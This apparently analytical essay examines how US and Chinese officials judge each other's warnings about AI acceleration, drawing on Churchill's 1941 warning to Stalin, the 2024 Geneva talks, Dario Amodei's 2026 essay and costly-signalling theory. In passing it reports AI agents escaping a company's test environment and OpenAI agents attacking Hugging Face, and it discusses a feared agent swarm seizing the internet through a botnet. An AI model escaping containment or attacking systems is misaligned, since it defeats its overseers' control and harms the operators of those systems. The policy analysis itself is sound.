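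Chinese state media also offer the reverse interpretation, in which American warnings are a sign of weakness. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, cites Chinese experts who attribute the whole American debate to anxiety about China closing the gap. The experts said that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to stop it both aim to contain China. If both positions count as evidence of containment, no American statement about the pace of AI could count as evidence against it, and an official who reasons this way can't learn anything from such statements, even true ones.

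### The argument from the sender's interest

A suspicious receiver doesn't have to show that a warning is false. It can argue that the warning is worthless as evidence:

1. The sender gains if we slow down.
2. It would therefore warn us whether or not the claim were true.
3. So its warning is no evidence that the claim is true.

If the sender is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning should not change the receiver's belief. A large enough bias in the sender has the same effect in cheap talk. This is better reasoning than calling a statement false because the speaker profits from it. The argument is valid, so a sender that wants to be believed has to show that one of its assumptions is wrong.

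The sender clearly gains relative to the receiver if only the receiver slows down, but it may lose if the warning starts a race.

The step from "it gains" to "it would warn us anyway" is weaker. A false warning may also hurt the sender by frightening its own voters and leading its legislature to regulate its own companies. The timing of the warning is also informative. Suppose that American officials would have warned about AI acceleration with a 60% chance in any year, whatever the facts, because they wanted China to slow down. The chance that they would have stayed silent for three years and then warned in the fourth is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 4%. A constant interest in slowing China down is therefore a poor explanation for a new warning. The receiver can reply, roughly as the Chinese experts in Qi's article do, that the interest did change, because the sender started to worry about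 its lead at about the same time.

A sender can also make it less plausible that it would have warned anyway by reporting a danger in its own laboratories, asking for nothing, or accepting the same limits it wants for its rival.

Reporting a danger at home is persuasive when it embarrasses the sender. American courts sometimes admit second-hand statements that damage the person who made them, on the theory that people seldom invent such things. An American official who tells Beijing that AI agents escaped from an American company's test environment is admitting a failure. Reporting AI acceleration is a less convincing admission because it also makes the company look good. A company might even advertise that its systems now do a quarter of its research. A sender would do better to report what went wrong as the company's research sped up, such as experiments that nobody reviewed or safety tests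 that fell behind.

A sender that asks for nothing has less to gain from lying. But the receiver may suspect that a request will follow in a few months, or that the sender is counting on the receiver to slow down without being asked.

Accepting the same limits does a lot to answer the suspicion of pretext but surprisingly little to answer the suspicion of bluff. Suppose a sender is six months ahead, and a year of real acceleration would extend its lead to twelve months. If both sides freeze their research for that year, the lead stays at six months, so an honest sender gives up the other six. A sender that had invented the acceleration would give up nothing, and if its rival had been catching up by four months a year, the freeze would preserve four months of its lead. One would therefore expect an offer of equal limits from an honest sender, but also from a bluffer afraid of being overtaken.

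Receivers also tend to treat a warning they distrust as evidence against its claim. A warning that provides no evidence should leave their beliefs unchanged. If a government's own scientists had already persuaded it that acceleration was 50% likely, it should still think so after a worthless warning from a rival. Stalin made this mistake about the German invasion in 1941, with grave consequences.

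### Churchill's warning to Stalin, April 1941

After the fall of France, Britain fought Germany without another great power on its side, while the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany. On 3 April 1941 Winston Churchill wrote a short message to Stalin. He said he had sure information from a "trusted agent" that the Germans had begun moving three of their five armoured divisions in Romania to southern Poland, and had cancelled the move after a coup in Yugoslavia. He added that Stalin would readily appreciate the significance of these facts.

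Churchill's message to Stalin was true, and he had excellent evidence for it from decrypted German radio traffic. He attributed the information to a trusted agent because revealing the decrypts would have risked the source. Stalin therefore received a claim about three divisions from a man who would benefit greatly if the Soviet Union prepared for war with Germany.

The British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, thought the message too thin to help and delayed it. He passed it to the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, on 19 April. The day before, he had given Vyshinsky a memorandum suggesting that if the war dragged on, some people in Britain might be tempted to make peace on terms that left Germany free to expand eastwards. This threat, which Cripps apparently meant to push Moscow closer to London, reached the Soviet leadership a day before the warning.

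Gabriel Gorodetsky, a historian who worked in the Soviet archives, makes Stalin's suspicion of Britain central to *Grand Delusion* (1999). He argues that Stalin feared Britain was scheming either to drag him into the war or to make a separate peace and leave him to face Hitler alone. The flight of Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, to Scotland on 10 May 1941 strengthened the second fear. Gorodetsky also points out that until June, British intelligence chiefs themselves doubted that Hitler would attack the Soviet Union and, much like Stalin, thought he was more likely to use his troops to extract concessions.

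Soviet intelligence was already dismissing warnings of war as serving the sender's interest before Churchill wrote. On 20 March Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, sent Stalin a report that included a fairly accurate outline of the German plan. He concluded that Hitler would most likely attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He wrote that rumours and documents about a war that spring should be regarded as disinformation from British and perhaps even German intelligence.

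David Murphy, a former CIA officer, blames Stalin more directly in *What Stalin Knew* (2005). He argues that the information was plentiful and often good, but that Stalin had replaced a frank intelligence chief with Golikov, who knew what Stalin wanted to read. Soviet agents inside Germany, who had no stake in helping Britain, reported preparations for an attack. In mid-June the state security service reported that its source in the German air force said preparations were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a "disinformer". On 14 June, eight days before Germany invaded, the Soviet news agency TASS blamed talk of war on forces hostile to the Soviet Union and Germany, and mentioned Cripps by name.

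Stalin was right that Churchill would gain from being believed, but he then made two mistakes. He assumed that Churchill would have sent such a message whether or not it was true, although it described a specific troop movement that Soviet agents in Poland could have investigated. He also distrusted sources with no British interest, so each report that agreed with Churchill made the supposed British plot seem larger. He needed only to ignore Churchill's message and judge his own agents' reports on their merits.

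If Gorodetsky is right, the British could have improved their chances by separating the warning from the threat of a separate peace. If Murphy is right, very little that Churchill did would have mattered, because Soviet officials had learned to discard unwelcome evidence. Both problems could arise with warnings about AI. A Chinese engineer who reported that AI systems were speeding up research in his own laboratory might find that his superiors had already dismissed the idea as American propaganda.

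The parallel is limited because Stalin knew a German attack was possible and that he would see the armies massing on his border, whereas AI acceleration leaves few traces outside the companies. Preparing for an attack would also have strengthened the Soviet Union against Germany, though it risked provoking Hitler. But restraining AI research would weaken the government that received the warning if the warning were false.

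### Geneva, May 2024

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but were soon disappointed. The Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

The Chinese delegation had expressed both suspicions at one meeting. It doubted the danger when it called runaway AI theoretical, and it questioned the purpose of the warning when it raised export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese reacted the second way because they see any American initiative that involves restrictions as "a trap". He thought they doubted the danger because they were, and remain, less convinced than Americans that AGI is close, so extreme risks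 seemed abstract to them and remote from how they were using AI. A sender can answer that kind of honest disbelief with evidence.

The Americans had little evidence of acceleration to offer in 2024, because companies had not yet reported that AI systems did a large part of their research. Seen from Beijing, the Geneva talks therefore support the charge that Washington would warn with or without evidence, since American officials raised runaway AI two years before the reports of acceleration. An American could answer that those officials raised a different, more general danger, which they believed in, but a Chinese official who remembers the meeting may not care about the distinction.

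In November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The limit applied equally to both, required little of either and did not affect China's chip supply. Neither side could check that the other was keeping its promise, so the agreement is weak evidence about trust. It does suggest that China's objection in Geneva was to restrictions that would fall mainly on China.

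### The Amodei essay and Beijing's reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most widely discussed warning about AI acceleration so far. He is a private citizen, and Washington had not asked him to speak for it. But his essay came from the leading side and combined a claim of fact, a call for restraint and a request for restrictions on the rival. Beijing answered it within two days.

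Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build the next generation. He also described the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

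The sections on China were harsher. Amodei warned that if China took the lead in AI, Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists among his proposals stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

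On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". As Stan noted, the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute gave a reason for this when he told the Global Times that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

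"Fearmongering" could be a charge of bluff, but most of the Chinese criticism was about pretext. *Targeting China's AI*, a Global Times commentary that called the essay a "Cold War playbook", accepted that AI brings security risks and "the danger of technological runaway", and described these as challenges for all of humanity. It objected that Amodei wanted to choke off China first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. More data from Anthropic would not have answered this objection, since the commentary did not deny the danger.

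Amodei gave his critics good material. He wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He presumably meant to reassure American readers, but a Chinese reader could take this as an admission of self-interest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In an earlier paper on the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic had also argued for tighter controls on computing power for Chinese laboratories so that democracies could "lock in" a commanding lead. Amodei's essay appeared four days after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models, which Beijing called groundless.

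The factual claim was also open to attack. Anthropic's own measurements, published the same month, showed no sustained doubling of pace from AI. "Drastically faster" may be consistent with that, since a 1.5-times speedup would be large. But Amodei gave no number in the passage, and an official who suspected a bluff could fairly ask for one.

Still, the accusation of pretext leaves much of the essay unexplained. Anthropic had already asked for chip controls without calling on American companies to slow down, so it did not need to call for a slowdown to ask for them again. Amodei described failures at American laboratories, including similar though less severe incidents at his own company. He also committed Anthropic to outside evaluators whether or not competitors did the same. Someone interested only in holding China back would have little reason to include any of this. A careful Chinese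 reader could discount the requests about chips, which Anthropic has an interest in making anyway, and give some weight to the warning about American laboratories.

The requests may not be strong evidence of bad faith. An American who sincerely believed that AI was advancing dangerously fast would worry that China might overtake a country that slowed down. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow too, Reuters reported. If a sincere American would ask for chip controls 70% of the time and an insincere one 95% of the time, a Chinese official who starts out thinking sincerity 50% likely should lower that only to about 42% on seeing the request. If the sender had left it out, the official should have raised the estimate to about 86%, because an insincere sender would rarely omit what it wanted most. A sincere sender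 is therefore much less credible if it makes the request than if it leaves it out, even though it considers the request prudent.

Amodei kept the combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. He restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He applauded the White House for setting up the incident channel, but also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". By then the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, as he had urged in September, though there is no evidence that his essay caused the rule. The limits on China were now binding, whereas the White House accord that Trump and the technology companies signed on 29 September left the American side, in the Associated Press's words, to "self-police".

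Anthropic did limit itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as saying the time would go to improving the model's security and alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. But six weeks is a small part of a lead that Americans measure in months, and a Chinese official cannot easily tell whether the company would have needed the time anyway.

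Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the remaining problem with ABC News. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to advanced computing, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### Chinese voices that accept the risk

Chinese officials and analysts can suspect American motives and still worry about AI. ABC News reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, had called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to that ministry, also accepts that the risk is real.

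Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, has suggested how the two sides could act on such concerns without settling the question of motive. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he said that the American proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. He thought named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help each side clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

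Sun's reasoning works well for incidents, which Chinese network operators could check for themselves whatever Washington's motives. It doesn't work for a request that China limit its research, because whether China can safely agree depends on why Washington is asking.

CICIR has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly urges the two governments to set up a way of defining urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. Shared terms would help most with the suspicion of bluff. An American official who says "recursive self-improvement" may mean that AI systems write most of a company's code, while a Chinese listener may take it to mean a machine that redesigns itself without people, and so reject a claim the official never made. If both sides had agreed that the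 phrase meant, say, AI systems carrying out at least half of the research steps without human correction, the listener would know what evidence to ask for.

Agreed definitions would also make a pretext slightly harder to sustain, because they would apply to laboratories in both countries. A government that declared a certain level of automation dangerous in Hangzhou would have to explain why it tolerated the same level in San Francisco.

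### The American version of the suspicion

American officials make the same argument about China. They argue that it is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down, so it would call for caution whether or not it saw any danger. By this reasoning, China's calls for caution are no evidence of danger, and Washington can discount Xi's proposals for a global framework on AI governance as easily as Beijing discounts Amodei.

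The Los Angeles Times described a pattern that Americans fear, in which Beijing says it is behind and obtains a handicap and larger concessions in the negotiations. Washington came to believe that the agreements resulting from China's entry into the World Trade Organization and from the cybersecurity talks under President Obama had disadvantaged American companies. Remler doubts that China's apparent lack of interest in AGI is a choice, and thinks China has simply fallen behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described a stronger suspicion in Washington, that China's focus on practical uses might be a "fake out" for a secret AGI programme.

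In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to Qi. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw a winner-take-all race. Given these beliefs in Washington, if China warned that its own laboratories had seen AI acceleration, many Americans would suspect a trick to make them stop, and others would take the warning as proof that they had to go faster.

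If both sides kept to equal limits, a slowdown couldn't both help China catch up and hold it in second place, so the American and Chinese suspicions can't both be right about the same slowdown. The two governments are probably imagining different deals. Johnson's objection makes most sense against a pause that binds only Americans, and the Global Times was objecting to a plan that restricted China's chips first. Each side may also expect the other to cheat, in which case both could reasonably refuse. If the sender states exactly which limits it would accept, for how long and from what date, the receiver can at least work out who would gain.

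Even an exact offer of equal limits may fail if the starting positions are unequal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down under a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which it would give up the throttling in exchange for pacing. Such a threat could give Beijing a reason to slow down even if it did not believe the warning, but it would also closely resemble what Beijing expects from a government using the warning as a pretext.

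## Costly signals: which costs separate honest from false warnings

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model cost the company something, but a Chinese official could learn little from it, because the company might have needed the time anyway. A cost makes a warning more believable only if a dishonest sender would have refused to bear it. Game theorists call an act that passes this test a costly signal. The name is a little misleading, because some expensive acts fail the test and an honest sender can sometimes pass it at no cost.

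### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence worked out the test for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He imagined employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. To isolate the signal, he assumed that education does not raise productivity. In his main example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much.

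Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education raises an applicant's pay by 1. It costs a less productive applicant *y*, so they won't get it if *y* is more than 1. It costs a more productive applicant *y*/2, so they will get it as long as *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups, even though the education makes nobody more productive. A requirement of 1.9 separates them no better than one of 1.1 and wastes more of the productive applicants' effort.

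A signal separates honest senders of a warning from bluffers if it passes two tests:

gain to an honest sender from being believed > cost of the signal to an honest sender

gain to a bluffer from being believed < cost of the signal to a bluffer

Suppose a government backs its warning about AI acceleration by halting its companies' largest training runs. Suppose also that being believed is worth 10 to an honest government or a bluffing one, but that the pause costs the honest one 6 and the bluffer 14. The honest government gains 4 by pausing and the bluffer would lose 4, so only the honest one pauses and its rival can believe the warning.

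If the pause costs the bluffer 8, the bluffer still gains 2 and pauses too. The receiver then sees both types pause and learns nothing. Once it realises this, it will stop rewarding pauses, and neither type will have a reason to pause.

| Cost to an honest sender | Cost to a bluffer | Who pauses | Belief after a pause, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 14 | Honest senders only | 100% |
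| 6 | 8 | Both | 10% |
| 6 | 14 for most bluffers, 8 for 30% of them | Honest senders and 30% of bluffers | 27% |
| 12 | 14 | Nobody | No pause to judge |

*Being believed is worth 10 to either type. Illustrative figures.*

The third row is the most realistic, because a receiver can only guess what a pause would cost a bluffer. In the fourth row, the signal fails for a different reason, which is that it costs too much even for an honest sender.

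When both types would pause, a longer pause can sometimes separate them. Suppose the costs of 6 and 8 are for a six-week pause and rise evenly with each week. A week then costs an honest sender 1 and a bluffer 1.33. Bluffers give up after 7.5 weeks and honest senders after 10, so a nine-week pause separates them. Spence's later chapter *Signaling, Screening, and Information* likewise assumes that a year of education costs one group more than the other. But lengthening the signal helps only if each added unit costs the bluffer more than the honest sender.

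The receiver also has to see that the sender has incurred the cost. If nobody outside a laboratory can tell whether its training runs have stopped, its announcement of a pause is cheap talk.

### Sinking costs, tying hands and Quek's two additions

The political scientist James Fearon adapted these ideas to relations between states. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat or commitment credible. A leader can sink costs by spending money now that cannot be recovered, for example to mobilise troops. A leader can also tie hands by arranging to suffer later if the commitment fails, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish the leader for abandoning. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book on tied hands, traces the second idea to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

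An honest sender loses nothing by tying its hands, because it intends to keep its word and so never incurs the penalty for breaking it. Sinking costs burdens honest and dishonest senders alike, so it separates them only if the honest sender has more to gain. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, but tying hands creates a greater risk of war because it makes backing down harder.

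Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ in two ways. Sunk costs fall in the present whatever the sender does next, while the costs of tied hands fall in the future and depend on what the sender does. Two other combinations of timing and dependence remain.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
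| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

Instalment costs are future payments that the sender has committed to make. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Reducible costs are payments that the sender makes now and can recover by keeping its word. Bomb shelters are Quek's clearest example, because they cost money in peacetime and save lives only if the country goes to war. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report and other alarming news shortly before he wrote the letter of 26 October 1962 that proposed a peaceful settlement.

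Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description gave X's signal one of the four cost structures and a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

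| Mechanism | Free signal | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

*Average credibility rating in Quek's experiments, from 0 to 6.*

For sunk costs and tied hands, only the high cost made the threat significantly more credible than a free one. Reducible costs made it more credible at both the low and the high level. Instalment costs had little effect, and the difference between a free signal and an expensive one could have been due to chance. Low-cost signals may do badly because, as Fearon conjectured, a sender that chooses a small cost when it could have chosen a large one seems half-hearted.

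The ranking of the four mechanisms is less certain than the effects within each one. A signal that costs nothing should be equally credible under all four, yet the ratings for free signals range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the descriptions evidently shifted ratings by up to 1.34 points, more than a high cost did in any experiment except the one on reducible costs. The participants were also ordinary Americans judging a threat between invented countries, so the results may not apply to Chinese officials judging an American warning about AI.

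An earlier set of Quek's experiments is more discouraging. Participants played a signalling game, and senders given a strong motive to fight were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had sunk costs. A government can therefore pass Spence's test and still fail to persuade a rival that does not apply it.

### Costly signals for AI

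*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test AI models. It counts licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and continuing verification and accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres as instalment costs. Its reducible costs include investments in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. The report recommends that governments rehearse such signals with both allies and competitors.

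This list covers costs a government could take on, but it does not establish which of them a dishonest government would refuse, and several look easy to copy. A government that wanted to exploit its rival's caution would still want interpretable models, because they are easier to control. It would also want good testing facilities, if only to improve its own weapons. By contrast, regular accounting for chips would hurt a government that was secretly continuing a large training run much more than one that had stopped.

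CSET also warned that signals can conflict with privacy and security, and that the companies leading AI development may have different interests from their governments. One of its three case studies covers the signals private companies send when they develop and release large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Anthropic initially held back Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. The case study treats this decision as an instalment cost, which showed that the company was willing to avoid a rush.

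### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

Most research on costly signals concerns whether a state is willing to fight. A warning about AI acceleration makes a factual claim, and the sender also wants the receiver to believe that its purpose is benign. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, concludes that signaling good intentions is usually harder than signaling willingness to fight.

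In coercive bargaining, a state wants its rival to think that their goals conflict so badly that it will fight rather than give in. In reassurance, it wants the rival to think that their goals are compatible. A state that is willing to fight can often prove it without giving up much, because it loses nothing by making a public threat it means to carry out, and the weapons it buys will be useful in the war. Signals of good intentions tend to require a sacrifice even from a state that has them. If a peaceful state cuts its army to reassure one neighbour, it becomes more vulnerable to all the others.

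An American pause in AI research (the fourth row of the table of pauses) would have the same drawback. It might reassure Beijing, but it would also help every other country that wanted to catch up, so an administration with no hostile plans toward China could reasonably refuse. If honest senders refuse, they will offer only weak signals, which dishonest senders can easily copy.

Yoder also argues that limits are good evidence of intentions only if they favour the receiver, because a hostile sender would sign an agreement that improved its relative position. A government that is ahead in AI therefore proves little about its intentions by offering limits that freeze its lead.

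A rising state's good behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions, because even a hostile state has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to do as it likes. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when its cooperation with American-led institutions did little to reassure American observers, who knew that even a hostile China would have cooperated while it was weak. If American AI research really is speeding up, the United States is the rising state in Yoder's sense, even though it is already the stronger one, and Chinese officials can apply the same argument to American cooperation.

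The receiver may also be unsure which issue is behind an action. In Yoder's example, China could be expanding in the South China Sea for the islands' natural resources, which matter little to Washington, or to control trade routes, which matters a great deal. A state with hostile aims will offer the less worrying explanation. Beijing has the same problem with American chip controls, which could come from fear of Chinese military AI or from a wish to keep China poorer.

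Yoder thinks reassurance is possible and suggests that the receiver can help. If the receiver takes some precautions against every sender, even those that seem friendly, a hostile sender gains less by pretending to be friendly. For example, China could keep building its own chip industry whatever Washington promised, and an American who wanted to lull China into dependence would then have less reason to make false promises.

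### When a pause is cheaper for the bluffer

The pause example assumed that stopping research costs a bluffer more than an honest sender. None of the works above tests that assumption for AI acceleration. The argument below is original to this analysis, and its figures are illustrative.

If AI systems have made a country's research 1.5 times as fast, it loses a week and a half of progress at the old speed for each week it pauses. A bluffer, whose research has not sped up, loses only one week. If being believed is worth 10 weeks of progress at the old speed, an honest sender will pause for at most 6.7 weeks and a bluffer for up to 10. Only a bluffer would pause for eight weeks, and a bluffer would also accept any pause that an honest sender would.

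The honest sender may also gain from stopping if it fears what its laboratories are doing. If it values the reduction in danger from each week of a pause at 0.7, its net cost falls from 1.5 to 0.8 a week.

| Sender | Net cost of each week | Longest pause worth making |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real acceleration, and the sender fears it | 0.8 | 12.5 weeks |
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 10 weeks |
| Real acceleration, and the sender wants to use its lead | 1.5 | 6.7 weeks |

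A pause of 11 weeks would now separate the frightened sender from both the bluffer and the sender with a pretext, but this result is fragile. If the frightened sender valued the added safety at only 0.3 a week, its net cost would be 1.2 a week, it would stop after about eight weeks, and a bluffer could again outlast it. A sender with a pretext might also value being believed at more than 10, because it gains more when its rival stands still, and could then sustain a longer pause. To interpret the pause, the receiver would have to know how frightened the sender was, which is one of the things it is trying to find out.

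A government can avoid this problem by choosing a cost that depends on whether its claim is true. One such cost is a stake that it forfeits if inspectors reject the claim. Suppose the stake is worth 20, being believed is worth 10, and inspectors would reject 80% of false claims and, by mistake, 10% of true ones. An honest sender expects to lose 2 and a bluffer 16, so only the honest sender will put up the stake. This result doesn't depend on the speed of the sender's research.

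The stake has to be larger if the inspectors are worse at telling true claims from false ones. If they would reject only 40% of false claims, a bluffer expects to lose 8 from a stake of 20 and will take the risk, so the stake has to be more than 25. If they reject true and false claims equally often, no stake will separate honest warnings from bluffs.

The United States could stake a policy instead of money by promising to withdraw its rule on remote access to AI chips if inspectors found that its claim of acceleration was false. Losing the rule would hurt Washington most if it had invented the claim to justify such restrictions. The promise would not expose a government that used a true claim as a pretext, because inspectors would confirm the claim and the restrictions would stay.

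A government can also spend money on preparations that are useful only if its warning is true. It could hire staff to monitor automated research at its own companies, or move up its deadlines for protecting hospitals and power grids from AI agents. Suppose the preparations cost 12, and a country that really faces acceleration recovers 10 of that in damage avoided. The net cost is 2 for an honest sender and 12 for a bluffer, who would rather keep quiet. In practice a bluffer would recover something too, since better-protected hospitals also keep out ordinary criminals. But a receiver can at least check whether the sender is preparing for the danger it describes, and has good reason to doubt the warning if it isn't.

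### Patell and Guest on demonstrating restraint

A rival that accepts the factual claim will still want to know what the sender will do with its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". They worry that a rival that expects trampling might start a war to prevent it. Their hardest case is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that its owner could get its way in every field indefinitely. They doubt such a lead is possible, but think a rival's fear of it could be dangerous anyway.

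Two problems make reassurance difficult. With the power-shift problem, a penalty that is large today may become trivial to a country once AI has made it much richer and stronger. If a country's economy grew tenfold, a $100 billion fine would be a tenth as large relative to its economy. With the type-shift problem, the sender may change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election or come to like having the power.

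Their appendix gives a limit on how much change a rival can tolerate. The rival weighs what it would lose in a preventive war now against the risk of being trampled later. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will keep the peace only while it thinks the chance that a restrained sender turns aggressive is at most 20 ÷ 100, or 20%.

Patell and Guest examine Quek's four mechanisms and find that sunk costs are poorly suited to separating honest warnings from false ones. Suppose a preventive war would cost the sender 10, and an aggressive sender would gain 30 from dominating its rival. A restrained sender would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 40, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive sender will therefore accept any cost that the restrained one would. Instalment costs fail for the same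 reason.

A tied-hands signal can work without revealing the sender's type. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of more than 30, even an aggressive sender will keep it. Both types then make the same promise, and the rival can rely on it whichever type it faces. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could impose so large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and a country with a decisive advantage might not care what other governments thought.

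| Mechanism | Patell and Guest's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Useful, but probably not credible alone |
| Sunk costs | Poorly suited, since an aggressive sender would copy them |
| Instalment costs | The same weakness as sunk costs |
| Reducible costs | Among the more promising, but unfamiliar and hard to make large enough |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Complete reassurance in principle, but very hard to build and verify |

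Their main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. A sender could wait until it got the deposit back and then attack, so they suggest using AI chips, which could stay in escrow indefinitely. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a country with overwhelming power might take it back.

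A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that always refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to know that the United States had no secret systems, and that the approved ones would not help build successors that lacked the guarantee.

For the near future, Patell and Guest propose several smaller steps. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes. They expect no single step to be enough, but think several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon changed its secrecy rules for AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were coming. They also think the United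 States is very unlikely to accept anything like escrow today.

They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival, which is the more realistic case. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then trample China. The combined risk is 7.5%, well under the 20% at which war becomes attractive in the example. Even weak reassurance may be enough to keep the risk below that threshold.

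An American warning about AI acceleration would put this at risk if China believed it. If the warning raised the first two estimates to 60% and 90% while China's estimate of American hostility stayed at 50%, the combined risk would be 27%. To bring the risk back to 20%, Washington would have to lower the hostility estimate to about 37%. A sender should therefore offer reassurance before its proof or together with it.

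### The company pauses of August and September 2026

American AI companies paused some of their work in the late summer of 2026, for reasons that had little to do with China. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

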